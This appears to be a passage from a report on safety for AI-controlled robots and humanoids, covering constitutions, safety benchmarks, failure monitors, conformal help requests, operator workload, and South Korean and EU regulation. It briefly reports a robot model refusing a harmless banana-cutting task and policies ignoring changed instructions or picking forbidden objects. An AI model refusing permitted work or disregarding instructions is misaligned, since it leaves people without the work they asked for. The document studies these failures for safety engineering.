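The best average was 84.3%, compared with 58.6% without a constitution, but most of that gain comes from the run with reversed values. For a normal model the gain is about four points, and some of it may be luck, because the researchers compared 339 constitutions on the same questions. The 32 rules without amendments did worse than no rules. The model without a constitution also had to judge whether the instruction was undesirable, which is a vaguer question.

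A two-line constitution called "Theory of Mind: Good Person", amended once, scored 88.8% with a normal model, higher than any other constitution in the table. Its score fell to 61.3% with reversed values. Detailed rules seem to matter most when the model's judgement is unreliable. Sermanet and colleagues give the example of a rule against leaving a fenced area, which a model can apply without any idea of what is good.

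They also argue that written rules are useful because people can read and change them. An employer can add a rule about fire exits without retraining anything, and a robot that refuses a task can cite the rule it applied. This advantage shrinks as the constitution grows. The best one is roughly 50,000 words long, which would take a supervisor more than three hours to read.

In a live demonstration, the model refused to let someone cut a banana because one of its rules protected fragile items. The model applied a sensible rule to something it was never meant to cover, and adding an exception for bananas would not prevent the same mistake with bread. Sermanet and colleagues accept that no constitution covers every case and that a model needs common sense to interpret its rules. I therefore think general rules only partly solve the foreseeability problem. They remove the need to list every action,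 but someone has to trust the model's interpretation in cases nobody has checked.

### Later versions of the benchmark

Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) published the next version, ASIMOV-2.0, in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* They tested leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. Given a written scene, those three identified the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. On questions about how a proposed action would change the risk, the best score was 74%.

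The models did much worse when they had to apply a robot's physical limits to a picture. In one example, the robot can lift 10 kilograms with each arm and no more than 20 in total, and the model has to point to the items that meet those limits. Depending on the model, it pointed at a forbidden object between 38.6% and 75% of the time. This weakness looks fixable, since one robotics model made the error less often than any of the major models after further training on only 200 examples.

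Eide and Holt cite these violation rates as evidence that models fail in cases like the insulin request, but the test does not show that, because it covers matters such as weight, grip and heat. A model could be bad at judging weights and still know that only nurses give out insulin.

In July 2026 Google DeepMind introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests a model directing a robot. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, the model has to refuse tasks that break operating limits and trigger a stop if hardware fails or a person comes too close. It also has to avoid giving the learned policy tasks that are infeasible or unlike its training, and ask for human help when an instruction or a scene is unclear. These tests are much closer to the decisions a robot faces at work.

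The company released Gemini Robotics ER 2 at the same time. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model did better than its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people. The model also halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) calls this kind of stop a key requirement of the standards for robots that work with people.

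Those standards also require a stated reliability, which a successful demonstration cannot establish. For its earlier 1.5 models, Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes stopping for people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Timing is also a concern. When Hansen and Xu's team asked ER 2 to find the moment of an event in a video, its average error was 0.96 seconds. That test did not measure stopping, but if a robot and a person were approaching each other at 1.5 and 1.6 metres per second, a stop 0.96 seconds late would leave them about 3 metres closer.

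### Answering questions and acting safely

A safety question helps a model answer correctly by describing the scene, often naming the hazard, and indicating that safety is the issue. At work, nobody asks the robot whether it is about to do something undesirable, so it has to detect a hazard such as the bearings and recognize why it matters before taking the next step.

The robot also has to carry out the planner's decision. In the LIBERO-Plus tests described earlier, robots often carried out their usual task after researchers changed the instruction. A planner could correctly decide to leave a tote alone, and the policy might still make the robot pick it up. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, finds that tests of written answers cover few of the consequences of physical action. It adds that resetting a simulation after a failure does not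 show that a robot could recover from one.

If a test checks only whether a tote ends up on the shelf, a robot can pass even if it swings the tote past someone's head on the way. Newer tests therefore score what the robot does throughout the task. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) checks its safety conditions at every time step. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) also assesses safety over the whole process, and covers 13 categories of hazard.

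*SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) gives each safety rule a margin, which is positive if the robot obeyed the rule with room to spare and negative if it broke the rule. A run counts as safe only if no margin is negative. For a rule that the robot must stay at least half a metre from an obstacle, the margin is the smallest value of *d* − 0.5 during the run, where *d* is the distance in metres, so the run fails if the robot comes too close even once. The simulated scenes contain no people, so the results don't show how a robot behaves around workers.

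### "Work quickly but safely"

Park Chul-wan, a professor at Seojeong University in South Korea, uses this instruction to show how hard it is to command a humanoid. In *Safety must come before profits in deploying humanoids*, Park (2026) argues that people interpret the instruction from context, but that it gives a machine two conflicting goals. He expects a machine without clear priorities to hesitate, shut down or malfunction.

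The conflict between safety and speed is sometimes easy to resolve. If the employer has set a separation distance, the robot can move as fast as that distance allows. Safety is then a condition that every movement must meet, and the robot chooses the fastest movement that meets it.

This stops working when nobody has said how much risk is acceptable. Suppose one route to the conveyor takes 40 seconds and carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting someone, while another takes 60 seconds and carries no such risk. A robot that weighs time against collisions will take the faster route if it treats a collision as less bad than losing 20 × 10,000 = 200,000 seconds, or about 56 hours, of work. Somebody has to choose openly how much weight a collision gets, or that weight may come from the training data, for instance from demonstrators who were in a hurry.

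One of the generated constitutions requires the robot to put other people's safety above completing its goals. Taken literally, this rule would make the robot take a ten-minute detour to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk, and might prevent it from ever picking up a tote. A usable rule needs a threshold below which a risk is acceptable, and the robot needs a decent estimate of the risk.

Park notes that people in the Korean debate often cite Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics as a minimum framework. Under the laws, a robot must protect humans, obey orders and preserve itself, in that order of priority. They rank safety above speed but contain no threshold. In tests by Sermanet and colleagues, a normal model given the laws matched human judgements 85.1% of the time, barely more than with no constitution, and ten rounds of amendments lowered that to 81.5%. Park wants the laws translated into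 engineering requirements such as sensor accuracy, response speed and reliable emergency stops.

### The same tote in two places

A rule about an object, such as "the robot may put totes on the floor", applies the same way wherever the robot is. A tote on the floor at the end of a rack is usually harmless, but in front of a fire exit it could trap people in a burning building.

A rule about the place works better. The integrator can mark the exits on the robot's map and forbid the robot to put anything down within two metres of them. Software can check that rule exactly, so no one has to rely on a model's common sense. The rule fails if builders move an exit and nobody updates the map.

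A general rule to keep the workspace safe also covers the new exit, but only if the model recognises the door as an exit and predicts that a tote would block it. The benchmark questions often state the context, for example that the model is a robot butler, but a robot on a warehouse floor may have to infer the context from a half-hidden sign.

The integrator can combine the two rules by letting the general one only add restrictions. The robot may then reject a spot that the map allows, but it may never use one that the map forbids. If the model misses the new exit, the robot does no worse than it would with the map alone. If the model mistakes other places for exits, as it mistook a banana for a fragile item, the robot loses some time looking for another spot. If the model rejects every spot within reach, the robot stays in the aisle, holding the tote.

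## Recognising an unfamiliar situation and asking for help

A robot that finds no permitted spot for its tote has a reason to call someone. It may not recognise a reason to call when the bearings spill, because its learned policy still outputs a movement, just as it does in a clear aisle. Engineers can therefore add a monitor, a separate program that checks the robot's sensors or policy and raises an alarm when something seems wrong.

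### What an alarm can mean

Some monitors test whether the input is unusual compared with the training data. Others test whether the policy is uncertain, for instance by running it several times on the same image and comparing the movements it outputs. A monitor can also try to predict directly whether the task will fail. Unusual input, an uncertain policy and task failure can each occur without the other two.

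An orange jacket makes the input unusual, but the robot may still carry the tote correctly. If two identical totes stand side by side, the policy may be uncertain which to take, although either would do. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) gives the similar example of a cup that a robot can grasp in several good ways. A robot may also be about to drop a part in an ordinary scene, with a policy that proposes the same faulty grasp every time.

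None of these checks catches the tote on hold. The scene looks normal and the policy's confidence is high, so the robot will complete a task it shouldn't be doing.

Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, combine two signals for vision-language-action models. One is based on the numbers that the policy's last layer computes just before it outputs a movement. If *f* is the list of these numbers now, μ is their average over the training data and Σ describes how they varied there, the distance from training is

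*d*² = (*f* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − μ).

One signal measures how far the current situation deviates from the training data, giving more weight to deviations in directions where that data hardly varied. The other compares successive plans. For example, if a policy plans 16 steps but executes only four before planning again, the new plan overlaps with the 12 remaining steps of the old one. If the two plans keep differing over those steps, the policy is probably no longer following a consistent course of action.

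On a real task with blocks, the comparison of plans scored 0.95 and the distance measure scored 0.73, where 1 means the detector separates failures from successes perfectly. On a task with a drawer and a different model, the distance measure did better, scoring 0.90 against 0.83. The combined detector raises an alarm if either signal crosses its threshold. It did well on most tasks but scored only 0.63 on one with cups.

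### A monitor for the robot's body

*RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor built for humanoids that use a learned policy to control walking and other whole-body movements. The monitor uses the robot's readings of its own body, such as joint positions, and no camera images.

The researchers first collected examples of normal motion by running trained policies for the Unitree G1 in NVIDIA's simulator and recording the readings. The policies covered walking, throwing and two dances.

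They then trained a neural network to compress the recent readings into a short code and reconstruct the current ones from it. The code is too short for the network to copy its input, so it must learn which readings occur together in normal motion. For each sensor channel *i*, it outputs an expected value μ*ᵢ* and a spread σ*ᵢ*. For walking, a version that predicts the next reading from the previous reading and command worked better.

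On the robot, the monitor scores every reading 50 times a second by how unlikely it is under this model. Leaving out a constant, the score for a reading *oᵢ* is

ℓ*ᵢ* = (*oᵢ* − μ*ᵢ*)²/2σ*ᵢ*² + ln σ*ᵢ*.

Suppose a knee angle is off by 0.05 radians. If the knee's normal spread is 0.01 radians, the first term is 12.5. For a joint with a normal spread of 0.1 radians, the same error adds only 0.125.

The researchers set the thresholds using three normal one-minute runs on the real robot. The threshold for each channel is its highest score in those runs plus five standard deviations. Another threshold, for the average over all channels, is the highest average plus three standard deviations. A score above its threshold or a reading outside its normal range triggers an alarm. The robot then switches to a response that engineers chose beforehand, such as a safe stop or a controlled fall.

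Engineers can also calibrate the monitor on simulated runs. It then flags every lasting difference between the simulated robot and the real one, which helped the researchers find badly tuned wrist motors. Calibrating on the real robot avoids constant alarms because the monitor treats such differences as normal, but it would also treat as normal any fault already present during the three minutes of calibration.

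After the alarm, the software traces the high score back through the network to find which channels contributed most, and when. A language model uses this summary, the joint movements and, if available, a camera image to pick a likely cause from 21 categories. Its choice was correct in 75% of 16 real failures, and with the image, its top three guesses always included the right cause. Munn and colleagues intend the diagnosis for engineers investigating afterwards and don't use it to trigger a stop.

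Researchers tested the RAPT monitor in 78 runs on a real G1 humanoid. In 63 of them they introduced a fault or disturbance, such as a push, a collision, an extra load, a delay or a failed motor. The monitor detected 56 of these, or 89%, and raised one false alarm in the 15 normal runs, or 7%. The best of three older detectors run on the same recordings detected 18 and raised two false alarms. In simulation, with thresholds that allowed false alarms in 0.5% of runs, RAPT detected 72% of faults on average, while the best alternative detected 38%.

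The detection rate is good for such varied faults, but the false-alarm rate is very uncertain. One false alarm in 15 normal runs is consistent with a true rate from 0.2% to 32%. Those runs lasted ten minutes at most and totalled less than 150 minutes, so one alarm in that time would mean more than three in an eight-hour shift. The researchers also chose the faults themselves and tested only one robot over a short period.

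RAPT would probably detect the bearings only when the robot's foot began to roll on one. It has no information about the worker kneeling three metres away, so a robot that works near people also needs a monitor for its cameras or its policy.

### Predicting failure from inside the policy

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small network, VLA-TuG, attached to two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. At each step, VLA-TuG reads the model's internal activations and outputs a failure score and a guess at the kind of failure, such as a missed grasp. This adds about an eighth of a millisecond per step.

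Some failure detectors learn from every moment of a failed run, and others need no failed runs. Podolinsky and colleagues used each failed run only up to the point where something went wrong, because the rest shows what a run looks like once it's too late to prevent the failure. They also counted a detection only if the alarm came no later than the failure. Another AI model, Gemini, labelled the moment of failure from video, so those times are somewhat uncertain.

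Their main score is the share of failures caught in time, averaged over thresholds that give false alarms in 0 to 40% of successful runs. An alarm that went off at random, equally often in successful and failed runs, would score at most about 20%.

| Test | Tasks seen in training, % | Unseen tasks, % |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, individual tasks held out | 67.9 | 40.2 |
| Simulation, a whole skill held out | 67.8 | 39.0 |
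| Real robot | 47.6 | 25.8 |

On a real robot doing an unseen task, the detector was barely better than chance. This is a serious weakness because a company would most want a warning when a task is unfamiliar. However, the real-robot results cover only eight tasks, and the best learned alternative did no better.

Even a good detector produces many false alarms if failures are rare. Podolinsky and colleagues use Bayes' rule to work out the chance that an alarm is real:

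P(failure | alarm) = *pD* / (*pD* + (1 − *p*)*A*),

where *p* is the share of runs that fail, *D* is the share of failures that trigger an alarm and *A* is the share of successful runs that do. Take *D* = 0.9 and *A* = 0.1. If half of all runs fail, 90% of alarms are real. If 2% fail, as ZhaoFeng's claimed success rate would imply, only 16% are. The better the robot gets at its job, the less each alarm means, unless the detector improves along with it.

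### Asking for help with a statistical guarantee

A robot can also ask for help before it acts. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system that does this with a statistical guarantee. A language model lists up to four possible next steps, adds "an option not listed here", and assigns each option a probability. If exactly one option is plausible enough, the robot acts on its own. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

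The researchers decide what counts as plausible enough using conformal prediction, a method that turns a model's unreliable confidence into sets of answers with a known error rate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the general method.

1. Engineers collect 99 calibration cases that the model has not trained on, and a person marks the right option in each.
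2. The score of a case is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option, so a high score means the model was badly wrong.
3. The engineers sort the 99 scores. For *n* cases and an allowed error rate α, the threshold is the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With a 90% target this is 100 × 0.9 = 90, the 90th smallest score.
4. In a new case, an option passes if 1 minus its probability is no higher than the threshold.

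Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.7, so an option needs a probability of at least 0.3. On an ordinary afternoon the model gives 0.85 to "put the tote on the conveyor". Only that option passes, so the robot does it. After the spill the model might give 0.45 to waiting, 0.35 to walking around the worker and 0.15 to putting the tote down. Two options pass, so the robot asks which one it should do.

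The guarantee follows from counting. If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking of all the scores. The right option passes in 90 of those places. This holds even if the model is poor, because its high scores in calibration loosen the threshold and make the robot ask for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced their language model with GPT-3.5, the planner still met its target but asked for help in 86% of cases, up from 67%.

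The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets. With only 99 cases, about 46% of sets give a true rate below 90%, though usually by just a few points. To address this, Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a stricter threshold, which gave them 99% confidence of meeting their target. Labelling the cases took one and a half to four hours.

The guarantee also applies to all cases combined, including those where the robot asks. If a robot asks in 80 cases out of 100 and acts alone in 20, all ten permitted errors could fall among those 20, making it wrong half the time it acts alone. If spills make up 1% of cases, the robot could get every spill wrong and still meet the target.

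In one test, a robot arm sorted food items according to a person's preferences, some of which were unknown to the model. With help, the arm completed 74% of the tasks, just short of the 75% target, compared with 38% without help. But it asked for help in 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. In an office kitchen, the robot chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed the task only 76% of the time, because it couldn't always carry out the plan.

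Later systems try to ask for help less often and to take the robot's own abilities into account. *Introspective Planning* (2024) has the model write an explanation before it rates the options, and shows cases where KnowNo acted too boldly or asked unnecessarily. Yuan and colleagues test what the policy can physically do. Their system draws ten possible movements from the policy, predicts the outcome of each and describes that outcome in words. A second model then assesses which descriptions match the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option.

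If one outcome passes, the robot carries it out. If several pass, it asks a question, and if only "none of the above" passes, it asks a person to steer it through the task. On a task with a cup, people had to intervene during 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when they decided when to step in and 16% when disagreement between several policies triggered the request. A question counted as one step. The tests had only 40 trials per task, and the system checked its options only two or three times in each, so it wouldn't react to a worker who kneels down between checks.

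### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

The counting argument fails under distribution shift, when the new case comes from a different source than the calibration cases. The robot is then no longer guaranteed to recognise its own uncertainty. After a spill, the right option may tend to get a lower probability than it did on ordinary days, so it passes less than 90% of the time. The model could also give 0.95 to carrying the tote to the conveyor, without accounting for the bearings. Only that option would pass, and the robot would walk on without asking.

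*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists ordinary reasons a robot's working conditions can come to differ from its training, including worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in how operators behave. Changes to the robot's own safety margins can also be a cause. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that updating these margins changes the robot's behaviour, which can change the situations it meets and invalidate the guarantee behind the new margins.

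Podolinsky and colleagues measured how much unfamiliar tasks affect failure detectors. Across 14 training runs, a standard conformal threshold kept false alarms below the chosen rate in 57–71% of runs on familiar tasks. This is close to what theory predicts, since the method guarantees the rate only on average. On unseen tasks, the threshold kept false alarms below that rate in at most 21% of runs.

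The simplest fix researchers have proposed is to collect new calibration cases whenever conditions change, as Yuan and colleagues do after they update the policy, but someone has to notice the change first.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) reweights the existing calibration cases instead. Suppose a person was nearby in 10% of the calibration cases and is nearby in 40% of cases at the new site. Each calibration case with a person gets a weight of 40/10 = 4, each of the others gets 60/90 = 0.67, and the engineers find the threshold from the weighted scores. A company could estimate the weights from unlabelled camera images recorded at the new site. The method assumes that the right action in a given scene stays the same, which is not true for the batch on hold. Reweighting also can't help with a kind of scene that never occurred in calibration.

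A more cautious approach allows for any shift up to a certain size. If the move to a new site changes the probability of any event by at most five percentage points, engineers can aim for 95%, use the 95th smallest of the 99 scores, and still be sure of 90%. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) covers such methods. Their weakness is that engineers must assume a limit on the shift without knowing how large it will be.

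A robot can also adjust its estimate of its own uncertainty as it works. In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024), a robot learned to wipe a whiteboard with occasional corrections from a person. When the person switched from straight strokes to a zigzag, the robot's uncertainty estimate grew until it asked for help. This works for lasting changes, but the robot needs some feedback before it can adjust, and a spill may be over by then.

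Podolinsky and colleagues' calibration procedure looks for a threshold that meets one target for false alarms and another for timely detection, both with 90% confidence. If the data don't support such a threshold, it returns none, which happened in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs. The thresholds it returned met both targets every time on familiar tasks, but on unseen tasks they met the false-alarm target in only 40–86% of runs. An employer is probably better off being told that no threshold was found than relying on one that doesn't work, though even a threshold that passes calibration gives limited protection in an unfamiliar situation.

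None of these repairs covers the first event of its kind, so the robot needs rules, such as the distance limits described earlier, that work even when it doesn't recognise that an event is new. Monitors are worth adding because they catch some of the events for which those rules are wrong or incomplete.

### The person who answers

Suppose a robot's monitor has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm each minute, which is compatible with the one false alarm in the G1 tests. Over eight hours, it would raise an average of 480 × 0.01 = 4.8 false alarms. An operator with 20 robots would get 96, or one every five minutes.

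If each false alarm takes three minutes to sort out, false alarms fill about 60% of the operator's shift. Because they arrive unevenly, a robot may have to wait for help. In a standard queueing model, with alarms at random times and handling times that vary around three minutes, the average wait is about three minutes. If a company increases the number of robots per operator by half, to 30, the average wait rises to about eight minutes, which a robot might spend standing in an aisle with a tote.

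Dangerous events are much rarer. If a serious spill happens once a month among the 20 robots, the operator deals with about 2,000 false alarms for each spill and will be strongly inclined to assume the next alarm is false too.

Remote operators collect demonstrations and also guide robots through tasks the robots can't yet do alone. In October 2025 the humanoid maker 1X began taking orders for NEO, a household robot, and offered to have its staff steer the robot remotely through chores it had not learned. Companies rarely publish how often operators step in at factories or how many robots each operator covers. Without those figures, a buyer can't tell whether a fleet of 100 robots needs two operators or twenty.

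In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. An operator watching a wall of camera images for rare problems has a similar job, so it makes sense for the robot to call the operator rather than rely on the operator to notice a problem. But this only helps if the alarms are accurate enough for people to take them seriously.

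Delay is harder to fix. In experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s, people controlling a remote arm through a delayed signal learned to make one small movement at a time and wait to see the result. That works for an arm at a bench but not for a robot losing its balance. In the fall that Wen simulated, based on videos of real robots, the robot's weight had shifted too far about 1.2 seconds after a foot first slipped. An operator would need most of that time just to realise what the camera was showing. The connection can also fail, as it did with the robot that thrashed on the floor in Beijing.

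A remote operator can help with decisions that can wait, such as whether to go around a spill or where to put a tote. Before asking for help, the robot has to reach a state in which waiting is safe. The software on the robot has to deal with a slipping foot or a person's hand that suddenly comes too close.

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes over the routine work and leaves people the cases its designers couldn't automate. Those cases need the most skill, but operators no longer get the daily practice that maintains it. As humanoids improve, an operator might steer one only a few times a week, always in an unusual situation. Employers can provide regular practice, for example by having operators do some ordinary tasks by remote control or rehearse handling spills in a simulator. This practice takes working time, so it reduces the savings from having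 one person cover many robots.

The statistical guarantee also depends on correct answers, because Ren and colleagues assume that the person always picks the right option if it is on the list. If a robot with a 90% target asks in two thirds of cases and the person answers one in ten of those questions wrongly, success can fall to about 83%. A hurried operator looking through a head camera that a rack partly blocks may well make more mistakes. The worker beside the bearings could probably answer sooner and with better information, if the robot could ask her.

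Whoever answers the robot's request for help, the robot then has to start moving again, which is itself a hazard. Of the 126 events Wen collected, six involved stopping or restarting, and another eight involved a person who was startled, typically by an abrupt movement or an unexpected restart. A nearby worker may have moved closer while the robot was waiting and may not know that someone in another building has just told it to walk.

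## Who sets the limits in law

Suppose the operator who restarts the robot sees the worker still kneeling in the aisle, leaving too little room for the robot to pass at the distance its safety controller requires. The operator can tell the robot to wait, but whether the operator may let it pass closer to the worker depends on who has authority over the distance limit.

### Four powers over a limit

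Authority over a limit is the recognised power to set it, tighten it, widen it or suspend it. Take the separation distance of 1.7 metres from the earlier example:

- Setting the limit means choosing 1.7 metres in the first place.
- Tightening it means restricting the robot further, for instance by requiring 2.5 metres.
- Widening it means giving the robot more freedom, for instance by letting it come within 1 metre.
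- Suspending it means lifting it for a particular time or purpose and keeping it in force otherwise, perhaps so that the robot can lift a shelf off a trapped worker's leg.

The authority to set a robot's limits is different from the ability to change them. A technician who knows the password can change the robot's distance setting without having the right to, and a factory inspector may have the right to forbid a task without having access to the software. Pressing the stop button doesn't suspend a limit, because it reduces what the robot may do.

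The law tends to let many parties tighten a limit but only a few loosen it, because wrongly loosening a limit is usually more harmful than wrongly tightening it. An employer who doubles the distance between robots and people usually loses some time, but one who halves it may get somebody hurt. The table shows the usual pattern, though the details differ between countries.

| Party | Set | Tighten | Widen | Suspend |
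|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Limits built into the robot, and its intended use | Yes | After a new risk assessment | For testing or maintenance |
| Maker of the AI model | Permitted uses of the model, by contract | In new terms | In new terms | By agreement with a customer |
| Integrator | Speeds, distances and zones at one site | Yes | Within the manufacturer's limits, after reassessment | During set-up, with other protection in place |
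| Employer | Tasks, places and staff training | Yes | Its own rules only | Its own rules only |
| Standards body | A common minimum, which binds if a law or contract adopts it | In a new edition | In a new edition | No |
| Regulator | The legal minimum | By rule or order | By changing the rule | By granting an exemption |

The maker of the AI model has the least direct power over a particular robot. Google DeepMind can forbid customers from using its planning model in safety-critical work, but it doesn't inspect their workplaces.

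Standards aren't law, but companies have to follow them once customers or regulators demand certification, Carole Franklin told ZDNet Korea. Franklin directs standards development at the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), the American trade body for the robot industry. In South Korea, whether a legal limit applies can also depend on a standard.

### South Korea's fence rule

Article 223 of South Korea's workplace safety rules requires employers to put a fence, normally at least 1.8 metres high, around an industrial robot while it is running. Where a conveyor leaves no room for a fence, they must install a pressure mat, a light curtain or another device that detects people. An employer may leave out these protections if the labour minister accepts that the robot meets a Korean or internationally recognised safety standard.

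Robot arms designed to work near people can use this exception if they meet the Korean version of ISO 10218. Two-legged humanoids can't, because no safety standard for them exists yet. Park Ji-hoon, an adviser at the law firm Hwawoo, makes this point in ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 로봇이 산업현장서 사고친다면?*. He adds that a humanoid fits neither the definition of a fixed industrial robot nor the idea of a robot cell, and he calls the result a regulatory vacuum.

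In South Korea, the government set the limit, and an employer may tighten it by building a stronger fence. The labour minister has the formal power to widen it. In practice, the minister needs a standard to cite, so widening the limit also depends on an ISO committee that has no legal authority in the country.

The fence protects people from a real danger. Park says accidents with industrial robots killed about three people a year in South Korea over the past decade, and that the number has been rising for three years. But fencing in a robot that is meant to walk between workstations removes much of the reason for buying it.

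### The exemption for 20 humanoids

On 13 October 2026 a committee of the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources exempted 20 two-legged humanoids from the fence rule. The robots come from the South Korean company Robros. Capital's *Coreea de Sud dă undă verde roboților umanoizi în fabrici* lists the four firms that will test them:

- Nepes will have them clean parts used in semiconductor packaging.
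- Sungwoo Hitech will have them position car-body components.
- The shipbuilder HD Hyundai Samho will have them stack scaffolding supports.
- Delivery Lab will have them handle and carry packaging for chilled goods.

The committee used a regulatory sandbox, a procedure that lets a company test a product without meeting all the usual rules. Such exemptions apply only within a set area, period and scale, according to 한경닷컴's *자율주행 로봇·셔틀버스 등 '규제샌드박스' 통과*. The committee therefore suspended the fence rule only for Robros's project, and the rule still applies to other manufacturers.

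The industry minister, Kim Jeonggwan, told the committee that AI was changing production faster than ever and that investment stalls when rules fail to keep up, as 서 (2026) reports in *‘안전펜스’ 갇혔던 로봇, 족쇄 풀려…반복 자동화 넘어 ‘M.AX 혁신’ 신호탄*. This is a reasonable argument for allowing a trial, but it has little bearing on what should protect workers in place of the fence. The labour ministry, whose main concern is safety, is responsible for the fence rule, while the ministry that runs the sandbox exists to promote industry. 서 describes the decision as a joint effort by the ministries for industry, safety and data, so the labour ministry presumably had a say.

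Capital, citing the newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun, reports that additional safety standards apply to the trial but does not list them. The committee also attached conditions to other projects. At the same session, it allowed four-legged robots to patrol parks and riverside paths in the city of Cheonan if they met additional requirements, according to Qazinform's *South Korea to use four-legged patrol robots to guard public spaces*.

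The conditions attached to an exemption matter more than the exemption itself. A rule that people must stay 3 metres from a moving robot would keep them apart, as a fence does. If the only condition is staff training, workers will depend mainly on the robot's own safety functions.

In September 2025, the same committee granted a conditional exemption for Alice, a two-legged robot from the company AeiROBOT, although some newspapers called the 2026 decision the first time South Korea had let humanoids onto factory floors. ZDNet Korea's *제조업 인력난 해법"…에이로봇, 휴머노이드 실증 박차* describes a 21-month trial in which Alice would load and unload metal-cutting machines, starting at a robot-parts factory in Siheung. The 2026 decision is larger and covers more industries, but the committee used the same power to make it.

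### What the trial could change

星島日報's *南韓放寬安全規例，批准首批20台人形機械人進入工廠測試* (2026) reports that the government plans to use the trial data to rewrite its safety standards. Capital reports only that the government plans to examine whether to change the general rules. Either way, a temporary suspension of the rules for 20 robots may lead to a wider limit for every humanoid in the country.

Twenty robots can't supply strong evidence about serious injuries. If each works eight hours a day, 250 days a year, together they run for 40,000 hours a year. By the 3/*T* rule used earlier, a year without an injury would show only that the rate is probably below 75 per million hours. That upper limit is 75 times the dangerous failure rate that the 2025 robot standard allows a safety function.

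The trial can still provide evidence about more frequent events, such as falls, emergency stops, blocked aisles and people coming closer than planned. Regulators could use this evidence to find out which protections fail and how often. They would need Robros and the four firms to report every such event, though all of them would benefit from a relaxed rule.

They would also need to know how many people were watching the robots. In ZDNet Korea's *올해 휴머노이드 실증 확대…공정·안전·데이터 관건*, Ryu Yo-el of the Korea Institute for Robot Industry Advancement, a state body, describes South Korea's first publicly funded humanoid trials, which used 12 robots in 2025. Ryu mentions pictures of 20 people attending to one humanoid and questions whether that is efficient. A trial with that many attendants would also be a poor guide to safety on a night shift with one supervisor.

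### Robots before rules

The same institute has begun drafting a safety guideline and test criteria for humanoids, according to 김 (2026), in *휴머노이드 가이드라인 마련 착수…내년 시범보급 등 확산 대응*. Ministries are reviewing the draft, and tests on real robots and comments from industry will shape the details. The drafters have to consider the robot's weight, walking speed and joint power, as well as falls, dropped objects and wrong decisions by the AI.

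On 23 October Lim Ki-geun, who heads the government's policy coordination office, promised a committee chaired by the president that he would clarify when an employer may do without a fence and prepare a safety guide for humanoids (세계일보, *국조실장 "내년 상반기 전국 권역별 초광역특구 지정"*). A clear list of conditions would move some power from the committee to employers, who could then check for themselves whether they qualify.

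The robots will probably arrive before most of these rules. The government plans to buy and distribute about 1,700 robots in 2027, including 250 Korean-made humanoids for universities and research institutes, and about 5,000 in total by 2030. 김 reports that the industry expects dedicated safety standards around 2029 at the earliest, and that a safety certification centre in Daegu is due for completion in 2030. 세계일보's *KTL, ‘AI 휴머노이드 안전·보안 기술 세미나’…산·학·연 협력 강화* (2026) reports that a separate five-year project to build safety and security testing for humanoids started only in 2026.

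For now, employers bear most of the legal risk. Under South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act, a manager responsible for a workplace where someone dies can face at least a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won. Even if the robot's AI made the decision, Park Ji-hoon expects investigators to work backwards from the accident, checking whether the manager failed to remove a foreseeable risk and whether the company's risk assessment met the legal standard.

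South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, might add duties for the robot's developers. The act covers "high-impact" AI, and companies are expected to assess whether their own systems qualify. According to 박 (2026), in *AI기본법 시행..."안전은 규제 아닌 무기"*, a company first checks whether its system operates in one of 11 areas, such as energy, health care or transport. It then weighs five factors, including how fully the system is automated and whether a malfunction could do irreversible harm.

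박 expects most AI-controlled machines to qualify. But the areas he names don't include manufacturing, so the act may not cover a humanoid stacking scaffolding supports in a shipyard, even though the robot could kill someone.

### The European Union

European law gives the manufacturer most of the power to set a robot's limits and requires it to do so before the robot goes on sale. The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. A robot that reached the market in 2026 comes under the directive, while robots sold for Volvo's wider pilot at Ghent in 2027 may come under the regulation.

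A machine counts as complete under the regulation if the only thing missing is the software for a specific application that the manufacturer foresaw. This makes it harder for a company to avoid a manufacturer's duties by selling a humanoid without the software for a particular job. An integrator who joins a robot, a conveyor and other machines into a single system under common control counts as the manufacturer of that system.

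The manufacturer must assess the risks of a machine's intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse. If the machine works with a degree of autonomy and has what the regulation calls self-evolving behaviour, the assessment must also cover hazards that the manufacturer can foresee from the way it intends that behaviour to develop.

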